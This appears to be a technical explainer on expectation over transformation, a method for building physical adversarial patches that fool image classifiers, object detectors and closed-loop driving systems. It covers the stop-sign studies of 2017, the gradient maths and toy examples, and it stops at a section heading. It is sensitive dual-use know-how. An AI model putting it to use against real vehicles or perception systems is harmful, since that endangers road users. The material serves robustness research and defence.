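# Expectation over Transformation: physical adversarial examples against closed-loop and non-differentiable systems

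## Adversarial inputs and why they fail in the physical world

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The usual kind depends on one exact arrangement of pixels, so a slight zoom or tilt can undo it. Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for making adversarial examples that keep working when the viewpoint changes. It searches for a pattern whose average effect is large over a range of random transformations, such as changes of distance, angle and lighting. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) introduced EOT for still images, partly in answer to a claim that such patterns posed little threat to self-driving cars.

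Applying EOT to a vehicle or robot raises two further difficulties. First, a moving machine reacts to what its camera records, and its reaction changes what the camera records next, so the attacker cannot fix the set of views in advance. Second, EOT follows a derivative from the model's output back to the pattern, but real machines contain steps, such as rounding a number or deciding whether to brake, that have no useful derivative.

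### Finding an adversarial example by gradient

A neural network that classifies images gives each possible label a probability. Training adjusts the network's internal weights to lower a loss $J(X, y)$, a number that is large when the network gives the true label $y$ of an image $X$ a low probability. An attacker turns this around, holding the weights fixed and changing the image. Backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses, yields the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Moving the pixels along that derivative is gradient ascent on the input, and it makes the right answer steadily less probable. The cheapest version takes a single step:

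$$X_{adv} = X + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y))$$

The attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down depending on which direction raises the loss. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and clip the image after each one so that every pixel stays within $\epsilon$ of its original value. These versions are commonly called projected gradient descent (PGD). To get a particular wrong label, the attacker raises that label's probability instead of lowering the true label's.

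Tiny changes are enough because an image has so many pixels. If the score for a label behaves like a weighted sum of pixel values with weights $w_i$, then shifting each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the score by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, that sum has about 155,000 terms. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) found in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* that the score behaves this way only for small changes to a given image, in the region of the object that the network recognises.

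All this assumes that the attacker can compute the derivative. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs, while a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. Black-box attackers can still search by trial and error, or compute an adversarial example on a model of their own and hope that it also fools the target, which it often does. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), calls this property transferability.

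### From the printer to the controller

This is enough for an attacker who can edit the digital image directly. A physically realisable attack has to change an object or a scene, often with an adversarial patch, a printed region whose pattern the attacker optimises while leaving everything else alone. The pattern then passes through a chain of steps, and the attacker chooses only the input to the first.

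| Step | What determines the result | Usable gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Printer | Inks and paper, which the attacker can choose and measure | Not from the device; a fitted colour model can supply one |
| Scene | Distance, angle, light and weather, random from the attacker's side | Yes, if the attacker simulates the view with differentiable steps |
| Camera | Random sensor noise, fixed resolution and processing | Not through rounding or standard image compression |
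| Model | Fixed weights | Yes with white-box access, up to the final thresholds and label |
| Controller | Fixed rules that turn labels into braking or steering | Usually not through thresholds and votes |

An adversarial patch can lose much of its effect when it is printed and photographed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) made patches for five everyday objects with the default settings of a standard attack library. The average confidence of two object detectors was 0.97 without a patch. It fell to 0.66 when the patch was pasted in digitally, but only to 0.90 when the same patch was professionally printed. Part of the loss comes from colour, and part from noise that no printer could remove. In photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene taken 30 seconds apart, about 78% of pixels differed. That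 percentage counts even the slightest difference, so it measures how common the noise is, not how strong.

An attacker can build some of these effects into the search. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to learn what their printer could reproduce, then ran EOT over a model of the printing step. They also blurred the pattern during optimisation, because about seven of its smallest elements fell within each camera pixel from the air, so finer texture would average away. Their printed decals still had no detectable effect, but the test was too small to rule out the 12.1% predicted in simulation, since its upper bound was 13.3%. *AdvScene* (2026) still describes viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing and sensor noise as a central challenge for physical attacks.

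Later stages of the chain cause a different problem, because they can deprive the attacker of a useful gradient. OpenAI gives the example of a classifier that outputs only the word "airplane". A tiny change to the input leaves the word unchanged, so the derivative is zero and the attacker can't use it to work out how to alter the image. Images that fool the classifier still exist but are harder to find, so a missing gradient is poor evidence that the system is safe.

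Most experiments test only the model. Experimenters photograph a pattern, or film it from a passing car, and count the frames in which the model errs. These tests are open loop because the model's outputs don't affect its later inputs. In a closed loop, the controller acts on the outputs, the machine moves, and the camera records the next frame from a position that depends on the earlier errors. Open-loop tests measure component-level success, which is the share of frames or images in which the model errs, while closed-loop tests measure system-level success, which is the share of runs in which the whole machine does the wrong thing, such as driving past a stop line.

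### Printed images, 2015 to 2016

The experiments that led to EOT used classifiers and detectors that newer models have long since replaced. Their percentages are therefore of little use for judging current systems, though the arguments have held up better.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They used white-box access to Google's Inception v3 classifier to perturb photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They printed the results on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone, using 102 images per test. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten the photograph and crop out each image as a square of the original size.

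The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed, counting only images that it labeled correctly before the perturbation. With $\epsilon$ at 16 on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values, the rate was 12.5% for the one-step attack, 40.4% for the basic iterative attack and 72.2% for an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label. That last method reached 90.3% at $\epsilon = 4$. Attacks that tuned pixels more finely were thus less likely to survive printing and photographing. Among only the images that the classifier got wrong with high confidence, the basic iterative attack's destruction rate at $\epsilon = 16$ was higher, at 60.0%.

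Kurakin and colleagues did nothing to help their images survive printing and photographing, and they regarded their results as a lower bound on what an attack designed for the camera could achieve. But the viewing conditions were mild. They took the photos in ordinary indoor light with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page, and the straightening and cropping must have removed much of the remaining tilt and change of scale. Even this much survival may depend on the set-up. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the procedure with six images and a newer phone, and printing distortions made both one-step and iterative attacks fail when the attacks did not account for them.

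Luo and colleagues had already found evidence of this weakness in a purely digital test, first posted in November 2015. AlexNet's top five guesses included the right label for 78.4% of ImageNet images, but for only 0.5% after the smallest perturbation that would fool it. When they cropped each perturbed image to the object and resized it, accuracy returned to 78.0%. They reasoned that training teaches a network to recognise objects at many positions and scales, but not to respond in the same way to a perturbation that has been shifted or stretched.

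The near-complete recovery somewhat overstates the defence's strength, because a minimal perturbation only just moves an image across the decision boundary and almost any disturbance will push it back. With perturbations of a fixed size, still barely visible, cropping recovered 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. Luo and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows about the crop can defeat it, but a slightly different crop restores most of the accuracy. They concluded that a defender could always choose a crop that the attacker had not planned for.

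### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues extended the argument to road signs in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They targeted YOLO, a detector, which must find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each, whereas a classifier labels the whole image. They perturbed 100 cropped photographs of stop signs with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At the greater distance, the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% for the iterative attack, from 78% to 82% for the one-step attack and from 51% to 93% for L-BFGS.

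Greater distance sometimes helped the attack. Among signs perturbed to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate of the one-step patterns fell from 70% to 22% as distance increased. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the coarser texture of those patterns. The data therefore suggest that a pattern works best at a particular scale and less well at others. The figures at 1.5 metres also rest on a small sample, because YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs from that distance.

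They then fixed a camera to the windshield of a car, drove towards altered stop signs several times and ran the detector on the video. It rarely made mistakes. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball for two frames and was right in all the others. They argued that a car's control system could nearly always detect a stop sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames. Their title makes a stronger claim than their conclusion, which is that "we might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances".

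The argument has two gaps. First, none of the three attacks accounted for distance or angle, so their failure is little evidence about attacks that do. Lu and colleagues also conceded that their attack on the detector was weak, since much of its effort went to parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. Second, the drive was open loop, meaning the detector's output never reached the brakes, and nobody had tested the proposed majority vote. Lu and colleagues did ask the right question, which was whether anyone could construct a pattern that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

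Athalye (2017) responded within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, which accepted that ordinary adversarial images are brittle. In an extreme case, Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat a desktop computer, but labelled it a cat again at a zoom of 1.002. Athalye's paper with Sutskever followed a week later and compared three ways of making a cat pass for an oil filter at every zoom from 1x to 5x. Plain PGD worked only at 1x. An attack on five fixed zoom levels at once worked at those levels but failed between them, as Luo and colleagues would have predicted. EOT, which draws new zoom levels at random from the whole range at each step of the search, worked throughout the range.

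This answers Luo's point about the unplanned crop, as long as the crop falls within the range the attacker sampled. The work was weak evidence about roads, because Athalye and Sutskever used a single source image and a classifier, and for the printed version they offered only a phone video without counts. By the end of October, labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) had extended the method to solid objects, including a 3D-printed turtle, but the target was still a classifier.

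Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had made stop signs that fooled sign classifiers from several distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on that group's own videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifiers had received images cropped closely to the sign and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to place its own box and never does so exactly, so a pattern must also work when the sign is shifted randomly within the box. Lu and colleagues wrote in October that there was no evidence that any pattern could do this.

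In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) took frames from 12 videos of approaches to stop signs, computed the detector's stop-sign score in each, and adjusted a single pattern to lower the average score. This is essentially EOT with recorded views instead of random ones. When they pasted their first pattern into video frames digitally, Faster R-CNN detected the sign in only 1 of 110 frames. The same pattern failed when printed and stuck to a real sign, which the detector found in 121 of 185 frames, compared with 109 of 187 for an ordinary sign nearby. Only a far more garish pattern worked in print, with the sign detected in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for the ordinary sign.

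The opposing group, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), reported a stronger result the same month in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*. Their stickers on a stop sign kept YOLO from detecting it in almost every frame of a video until the camera was 3 or 4 feet away. To fool a detector, they had to simulate a wider range of physical conditions than for a classifier. They gave no frame counts, but said that a real autonomous vehicle would miss the sign and might crash. In July, Lu and colleagues had also drawn a conclusion about vehicles from results on video frames, but the opposite one. Neither group had tested a detector in control of a vehicle.

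## The objective and how its gradient is estimated

EOT starts from the ordinary targeted attack, which raises the probability of one chosen wrong label. Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one, $y_t$ for the chosen label and $P(y_t \mid x')$ for the probability that the classifier gives it. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{x'} \; \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

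The conditions keep $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of the original and each of its $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1.

To account for the camera, EOT inserts a transformation $t$ between the pattern and the classifier, whose input becomes $t(x')$. The attacker can't know which transformation the camera will apply, but can choose a transformation distribution $T$ that covers the likely ones. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, maximise

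$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ means the average over transformations drawn from $T$, weighted by their probability. The left-hand term is the average log-probability of the wrong label. In the right-hand term, $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference.

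The average log-probability is a surrogate for the share of views in which the classifier outputs $y_t$, because that share has no useful gradient. The logarithm also means that the objective gains little from views in which the attack already works. Raising the probability of $y_t$ from 0.9 to 0.99 in one view adds only 0.1 to that view's log-probability, while raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3.

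The distance term compares $t(x')$ with $t(x)$, the same view of the altered and original objects. For a solid object, $x$ is a texture, the flat colour pattern that wraps around the shape, and $t(x)$ is a picture of the object from one side. An onlooker sees only such views, in which one part of the texture may fill half the picture while another is hidden underneath. A distance measured on the texture would count changes to both parts equally. For a flat picture, comparing $x'$ with $x$ directly would often give a similar result.

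Athalye and colleagues compute $d$ by converting both images to LAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for colour, and taking the straight-line distance between them. Equal distances in LAB correspond to roughly equal differences in colour as people see them. But the measure adds up differences pixel by pixel, so a scattered change and a conspicuous shape can have the same distance. The earlier workshop version squares the distance, which makes it differentiable at $x' = x$.

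The attacker could set a hard limit on the average distance instead of using the penalty, but would then have to move $x'$ back inside the limit after every step, which is complicated to compute when the distance depends on many rendered views. The penalty needs only a gradient, but no value of $\lambda$ guarantees a given degree of resemblance, so the attacker has to try several.

An adversarial patch usually has no original pattern to resemble, so attackers constrain it in other ways, such as penalising rough textures or colours that a printer can't reproduce. In *AdvScene*'s tests, these penalties mainly affected smoothness and printability, while EOT with realistic viewing geometry made patches work from a wider range of views.

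### The algorithm

$T$ usually contains infinitely many transformations, so the attacker estimates the averages from random samples. One step of the search goes as follows:

1. Draw $N$ transformations $t_1, \dots, t_N$ independently from $T$.
2. Apply each one to the current pattern $x'$ and to the original $x$.
3. Run the classifier on each $t_i(x')$, and compute the log-probability of $y_t$ minus $\lambda$ times the distance.
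4. Differentiate each result backwards through the classifier and then through $t_i$, to get a gradient with respect to $x'$.
5. Average the $N$ gradients.
6. Move $x'$ a small step in the direction of the average.
7. Clip every value of $x'$ to the range from 0 to 1.

The attacker then repeats all seven steps with new draws. This avoids the gaps left by a fixed set of views, such as the five zoom levels in the cat experiment.

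New draws are slow when each one needs a new rendering. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step. This saves time, but it lets sampling errors persist. If one batch has too many views from the left, the next few will probably have too many as well.

### Rendering a texture as a linear map

Step 4 needs a derivative through the transformation. For the flat pictures this is easy, because each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels plus a constant. Three-dimensional rendering looks harder. A renderer has to work out which parts of the object face the camera, how perspective shrinks them and how the light falls on them. In a simple renderer, however, none of this depends on the colours of the texture. Once the attacker has fixed the pose, the camera and the light, all that remains is to look up colours and mix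 them:

$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

Here $x$ is the texture written as a list of pixel values. Each row of the matrix $M$ holds the weights of the texture pixels that contribute to one pixel of the finished picture. The vector $b$ holds the background and anything else that does not depend on the texture. If a picture pixel falls midway between two texture pixels, its row contains 0.5 twice and zeros elsewhere. Halving the brightness of the whole picture halves both $M$ and $b$, and adding the same amount of light to every pixel changes only $b$.

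The derivative of a linear map is its matrix. If $g$ is the gradient of the attacker's score with respect to the picture, the gradient with respect to the texture is $M^\top g$, where $M^\top$ is $M$ with its rows and columns swapped. This multiplication passes each picture pixel's gradient back to the texture pixels that produced it, weighted by how much each contributed. Texture pixels on the far side of the object have only zeros in their columns of $M$, so they get no gradient from that pose and change only when other draws bring them into view.

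Standard renderers compute which texture point each image pixel shows. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output those coordinates and built $M$ and $b$ from them, which avoided differentiating the renderer. They had to rebuild $M$ and $b$ for every new pose. Some real effects do not fit the formula. For example, light that bounces between parts of an object multiplies their colours together, and a camera sensor saturates in bright light.

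### When the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients

The attacker wants the gradient of an average, but the algorithm computes an average of gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat the two as equal when they use EOT against classifiers that randomly transform their own inputs. With $F$ for the attacker's score in a single view,

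$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[F(t(x'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\nabla_{x'} F(t(x'))\big]$$

For a finite list of transformations, the gradient of the average score equals the average of the gradients because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. A continuous range of angles or distances needs further conditions. *PASOA* (2024), a paper on the design of experiments, gives two standard ones. The score must be differentiable for almost every draw, and the size of its gradient must stay below a bound whose average over the draws is finite.

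Most image classifiers need a slightly more careful argument because they contain ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$ and so have a kink at $z = 0$. The textbook theorem requires the score to be differentiable throughout some neighbourhood of the current $x'$ for almost every draw. ReLU networks generally violate this, since a small change in $x'$ moves the kink to a different draw. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) points out this problem and proves a separate theorem that covers such networks.

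The score need only never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in $x'$ and, for almost every draw, be differentiable at $x'$. *A proof of convergence for the gradient descent optimization method* (2021) proves that the derivative and the average can be exchanged for a single variable under these conditions. They allow kinks but not jumps, so targets with jumps need other methods. For example, suppose the score is 1 when a number $x'$ exceeds a random threshold between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average score is $x'$, which has derivative 1. Yet the derivative is zero for almost every threshold, so the average of the derivatives is zero.

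The exchange also assumes that $T$ stays the same when the pattern changes. If the pattern influences which views the camera gets, then changing $x'$ alters the probabilities of the views as well as the score within each one. Writing $p_{x'}(t)$ for the probability of a transformation given the pattern, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives a gradient with two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{x'} F(t(x'))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[F(t(x'))\, \nabla_{x'} \log p_{x'}(t)\big]$$

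Ordinary EOT computes only the left-hand term. The other term is zero when a photographer walks around an object regardless of what the classifier outputs, but it is generally nonzero when a machine steers by its camera. The workshop version noted that EOT could cover views that depend on the pattern if the necessary derivative exists, but all its experiments used a fixed $T$.

### How many samples are enough

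When the gradient and expectation can be exchanged and the draws are independent, the estimated gradient is unbiased: its expected value is the true gradient for any number of samples. A single estimate can still be far off. If the gradients from individual draws have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $N$ independent draws has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the noise takes four times as many samples.

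As a toy example, suppose the attacker controls two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each between $-1$ and 1, and the camera is equally likely to get a front view or a side view. The perturbation gives the wrong label a score of $a + 2b$ from the front and $-1.5a + 2b$ from the side. The gradient for $b$ is 2 in either view, so sampling adds no noise to it. The gradient for $a$ is 1 from the front and $-1.5$ from the side. Its average is $-0.25$, so the attacker should lower $a$, but a batch with too many front views gives a positive average and leads the attacker to raise it. This happens in 36% of batches of eight and about 8% of batches of 40.

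Errors from different steps partly cancel over a long search. For a smooth, convex problem, the remaining error after $K$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/K + \sigma/\sqrt{K}$. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) uses this result to argue that attackers should reduce $\sigma$. Attacks on neural networks are not convex problems, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

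They tested this argument on a classifier that applies random transformations to many copies of its input and averages the outputs. It was 89% accurate on unaltered images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Standard EOT lowered this only to 71%, while an attack with less noisy gradients lowered it to 6%. The stronger attack averaged the classifier's raw scores over the draws before computing a loss, reduced the influence of some layers on the gradient, and added momentum, which blends each step's gradient with earlier ones. Adding only this form of momentum to standard EOT lowered accuracy to 23%, and making only the other two changes lowered it to 51%.

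Some of this advantage may be specific to the target. That classifier averages over many transformations before it chooses a label, so an attack that also averages first suits it well, whereas a model classifying a printed object gets one view at a time. But the experiment shows that a failed EOT attack is weak evidence that the target is robust, because the failure may come from noisy gradients or a poor optimiser.

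### The average view and the worst view

The toy example also shows how much the result depends on the probabilities in $T$. Suppose the attack succeeds in any view where the score is at least 0.8. Each row of the table gives the best perturbation for a different objective.

| What the attacker maximises | Best $(a, b)$ | Front score | Side score | Succeeds in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front view alone | $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 0.5 | Front only |
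| Equal-weight average | $(-1, 1)$ | 1 | 3.5 | Both |
| Average with 90% front, 10% side | $(1, 1)$ | 3 | 0.5 | Front only |
| The lower of the two scores | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | 2 | Both |

The ordinary attack optimises the front view alone, and the resulting perturbation, $(1, 1)$, fails from the side. The equal-weight average of the two views is $-0.25a + 2b$, which is largest at $(-1, 1)$, and that perturbation works from both directions. If the front view has 90% of the weight and the side view 10%, the average becomes $0.75a + 2b$. This is largest at $(1, 1)$, so the attack again fails from the rarer side view. The same happens whenever the front view's weight is above 60%.

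Losing the side view was avoidable, because $(-1, 1)$ succeeds in every view. It loses under the 90/10 objective because a weighted average favors a front-view score of 3 over a score of 1, although both are successes. The logarithm in the real EOT objective reduces this problem but does not remove it. Sampling also makes rare views harder to keep. When the side view has a 10% probability, 43% of batches of eight contain no side view, compared with 1.5% of batches of 40.

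Maximising the lower score protects the rare view whatever its probability. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, developed an attack of this kind. They sort transformations into $K$ categories, such as rotations or changes of brightness, and let $L_i(x')$ be the average attack loss in category $i$, which is low when the attack works. They then solve

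$$\min_{x'} \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i L_i(x') - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

The weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The algorithm alternates between a gradient step on $x'$ that lowers the weighted loss and a gradient step on the weights that raises the objective, so weight moves towards the categories where the attack does worst. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty on unequal weights. A value near zero gives the pure worst case, and a very large one gives the equal-weight average.

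If the loss in each view of the toy example is minus the score, the best $b$ is always 1 and the best $a$ is $-0.08\gamma$ until it reaches $-1$ at $\gamma = 12.5$. Setting $\gamma$ to 5 gives $a = -0.4$, and the scores are then 1.6 from the front and 2.6 from the side.

An attacker using EOT can give $T$ any probabilities, although Wang and colleagues describe EOT as the special case in which all $K$ weights are equal. Min-max therefore adds a way to set the probabilities automatically. Its worst-case protection covers only whole categories, because it still averages over the draws within each one. The proof of convergence assumes that the gradient of the loss changes smoothly, which ReLU kinks violate. The proof guarantees only that the algorithm reaches a point where small changes bring no further improvement.

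The gain was moderate. Wang and colleagues attacked four classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted an attack as successful only if it worked on the original image and on five transformed versions. Success rose by 4 to 7 percentage points over equal weights, for example from 55.9% to 60.0% on one classifier, which they report as an average relative improvement of 9.39%. The success rate averaged over the individual versions rose by less than 1.5 points.

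A later paper, *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023), attacked classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, using seven versions of each CIFAR-10 image. Min-max raised the share of images on which the attack worked in all seven versions from 26.0% to 30.5%, but lowered the average success rate from 55.3% to 52.2%. Success on the hardest version, the horizontal flip, stayed at 41.6%, so min-max must have concentrated its successes on the same images.

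Their own method shifts weight from transformations where the attack already succeeds to those where it still fails. It reached 31.1% on all seven versions while keeping the average at 55.3%. The result fits the toy example, where the 90/10 average was a problem because it rewarded extra score in a view where the attack had already succeeded.

The best objective for an attacker depends on who or what selects the view. If the target takes a majority vote over many frames, the attack can fail at a rare angle and still succeed overall, so a high average matters more than a good worst case. The worst case matters more when a defender chooses the view. Luo and colleagues proposed such a defense, which crops the image in a way the attacker had not planned for.

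### What the choice of $T$ rules out

The EOT objective includes only views in $T$, so any effect on other views is incidental. Suppose the toy example also has a view from above, outside $T$, where the score is $-2b$. Every perturbation in the table has $b = 1$, so it scores $-2$ from above, which is worse than leaving the object unperturbed.

Adding the view to $T$ does not solve the problem, because no perturbation works in all three views. Success from above requires $b$ to be at most $-0.4$, and success from the front would then require $a$ to be at least 1.6, which is beyond the limit of 1. The equal-weight average is still largest at $(-1, 1)$, so EOT would succeed from the front and side but fail from above. The worst-case objective does worse here, because its best choice is $(0, 0)$, no perturbation at all, which scores 0 in every view and succeeds in none.

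Athalye and colleagues give an extreme example of a $T$ that is too wide, a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value. The result carries no trace of $x'$, so no pattern can influence the classifier. In less extreme cases, a wider $T$ generally requires a larger and more visible perturbation. In the original two-view example, fooling the classifier from the front alone requires a limit of about 0.27 on $a$ and $b$. Fooling it from both directions requires a limit of 0.4 if the attacker maximises the lower score, or 0.8 if the attacker maximises the equal-weight average.

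An attacker therefore has reason to make $T$ no wider than the real range of views, but must guess that range. Athalye and colleagues accept that their $T$ only approximates printing, lighting and photography, but their printed objects were still adversarial. They also sampled each parameter independently, although a camera's distance and angle change together as it moves past an object.

Errors in the geometry can matter more. Many evaluations rotate, stretch and brighten a flat patch and paste it into a photograph. *AdvScene* compares this approach with real photographs of patches in seven scenes, and tests a method that places the patch in a 3D reconstruction of each scene. Success rates from the reconstructions agreed with the photographs 99.3% of the time, against 93.5% for flat pasting. Flat pasting was least accurate at close range and steep angles, where it could predict high success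 for a patch that almost never worked in reality. At a steep angle, a real patch narrows and may partly disappear from view, but a pasted one can keep its front-facing appearance. If the attacker's $T$ has the same fault, testing the finished pattern on new draws from $T$ will not reveal it.

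## Extending the method to a sequence of frames with feedback

The simplest way to apply EOT to a moving vehicle is to record an approach to the object and treat the frames as samples from $T$. If $o_k(x')$ is frame $k$ of $n$ with the pattern pasted in at the right place and angle, the attacker maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} F(o_k(x'))$$

where $F$ is the attacker's score in a single frame, as before. Lu, Sibai and Fabry did this with videos of stop signs in 2017, and the approach is still in use. The patch attack in *Off the Rails* (2026) optimises one patch, pasted onto other vehicles, for its average effect on a driving planner over all the scenes in a driving log.

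When frames are sampled uniformly from a recording, the probabilities in $T$ depend on how long the camera happened to spend at each view. If a car approaches a sign at constant speed from 50 metres to 5, half the frames come from beyond 27.5 metres, where the sign has less than a fifth of its final width. An attacker who doesn't want distant views to dominate can sample frames by apparent sign size instead. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 100 frames of one video reduce the noise in the gradient much less than 100 independent draws would.

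The more serious problem is that every frame comes from a drive on which the pattern had no effect. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020), in *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a car that starts to swerve sees the road from a new angle and steers back. They tried to cover such views by recording four drives per scenario in the CARLA driving simulator, one normal and three with random noise added to the steering. They optimised coloured rectangles on the road surface over all four recordings and tested the result in closed loop. With five rectangles, the average deviation from the normal path over 40 scenarios was 1.33, compared with 0.99 when they used only the normal drive. The noisy drives therefore helped, but they were also recorded on an unmodified road, so the views they add come from random steering errors and may differ from those a particular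 pattern would produce.

### The closed-loop objective

To include the vehicle's reaction, let $s_k$ be its state at frame $k$, meaning its position, heading and speed. Three functions then repeat at every step:

$$o_k = R(s_k, x'), \qquad a_k = \pi(o_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k)$$

The function $R$ renders the camera frame from the state and the patch, $\pi$ is the driving system, which turns the frame into an action such as a steering angle, and $f$ is the vehicle's motion. The attacker no longer scores frames but the states that the vehicle reaches over a rollout of $H$ steps:

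$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{s_0, w}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{H} \ell(s_k)\right]$$

Here $\ell$ might be the distance from the lane centre. The average is over the starting state $s_0$ and over $w$, which stands for everything else the patch can't influence, such as light and sensor noise. This is still an expectation over random draws, but the views now depend on the patch as well as the draws.

The gradient needs the derivative of each state with respect to the patch, $G_k = ds_k/dx'$. It starts at $G_0 = 0$, because the patch has not yet had any effect, and the chain rule gives

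$$G_{k+1} = A_k G_k + B_k$$

$$A_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\frac{\partial R}{\partial s}, \qquad B_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\frac{\partial R}{\partial x'}$$

$B_k$ is the direct effect of the patch on the next state, through the pixels of the current frame. $A_k$ carries earlier effects forward. Its $\partial f/\partial s$ part is the tendency of a car that is already off course to stay off course, and the rest is the car's reaction to the different view it now sees. The gradient for one rollout is the sum of $(\partial \ell/\partial s_k)\,G_k$ over all steps. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the same recursion, as a sum of products, for any system that applies one function repeatedly.

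To see what a fixed distribution leaves out, take the derivative of the score in a single frame of a rollout:

$$\frac{dF(o_k)}{dx'} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial o}\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial x'} + \frac{\partial R}{\partial s}\,G_k\right)$$

Ordinary EOT computes only the part with $\partial R/\partial x'$. The part with $G_k$ is the change in the current view caused by the patch moving the car earlier. It plays the same role as the term with $\nabla_{x'} \log p_{x'}(t)$ in the previous section, but captures the patch's effect on the car's path instead of on the probabilities of views. An attacker who replays a recording omits the part with $G_k$ and also computes the part with $\partial R/\partial x'$ at the wrong states, because those states come from the recording.

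### The better patch in the first frame can lose

Suppose a car's lateral offset from the lane centre, $y$, in metres, follows

$$y_{next} = 0.8y + e$$

The car starts at the centre, and the attacker wants an offset of 0.3 m. The controller removes a fifth of the offset at every step, and the patch adds a push $e$ by misleading the camera.

Patch 1 has the effect $e = 0.1(1 - y/0.3)$, which is strong when the car is at the lane centre, weakens as the car moves away, and would reach zero at 0.3 m. Patch 2 has a constant effect of 0.07.

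| Step | Offset with patch 1 (m) | Offset with patch 2 (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.126 |
| 3 | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.183 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 0.187 | 0.291 |
| 9 | 0.187 | 0.303 |
| Settles at | 0.1875 | 0.35 |

In the first frame, patch 1 pushes 43% harder than patch 2. By the second frame its push has fallen to 0.067, slightly below that of patch 2, and by the third step patch 2 has produced the larger displacement. Patch 1's displacement levels off at 0.1875 m, where its push equals the controller's correction, while patch 2's passes 0.3 m at the ninth step.

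A replay from the lane centre would wrongly predict that patch 1 takes the car past 0.3 m at the fifth step, because it would measure a push of 0.1 in every frame. Adding steering noise to the recordings might not correct this. If the formula for patch 1 also holds to the left of the centre, noise that is equally likely to go either way leaves the average push at 0.1. The attacker needs recordings centred on the path the car takes with the patch in place, which can't be made until there is a patch.

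### Four ways to optimise

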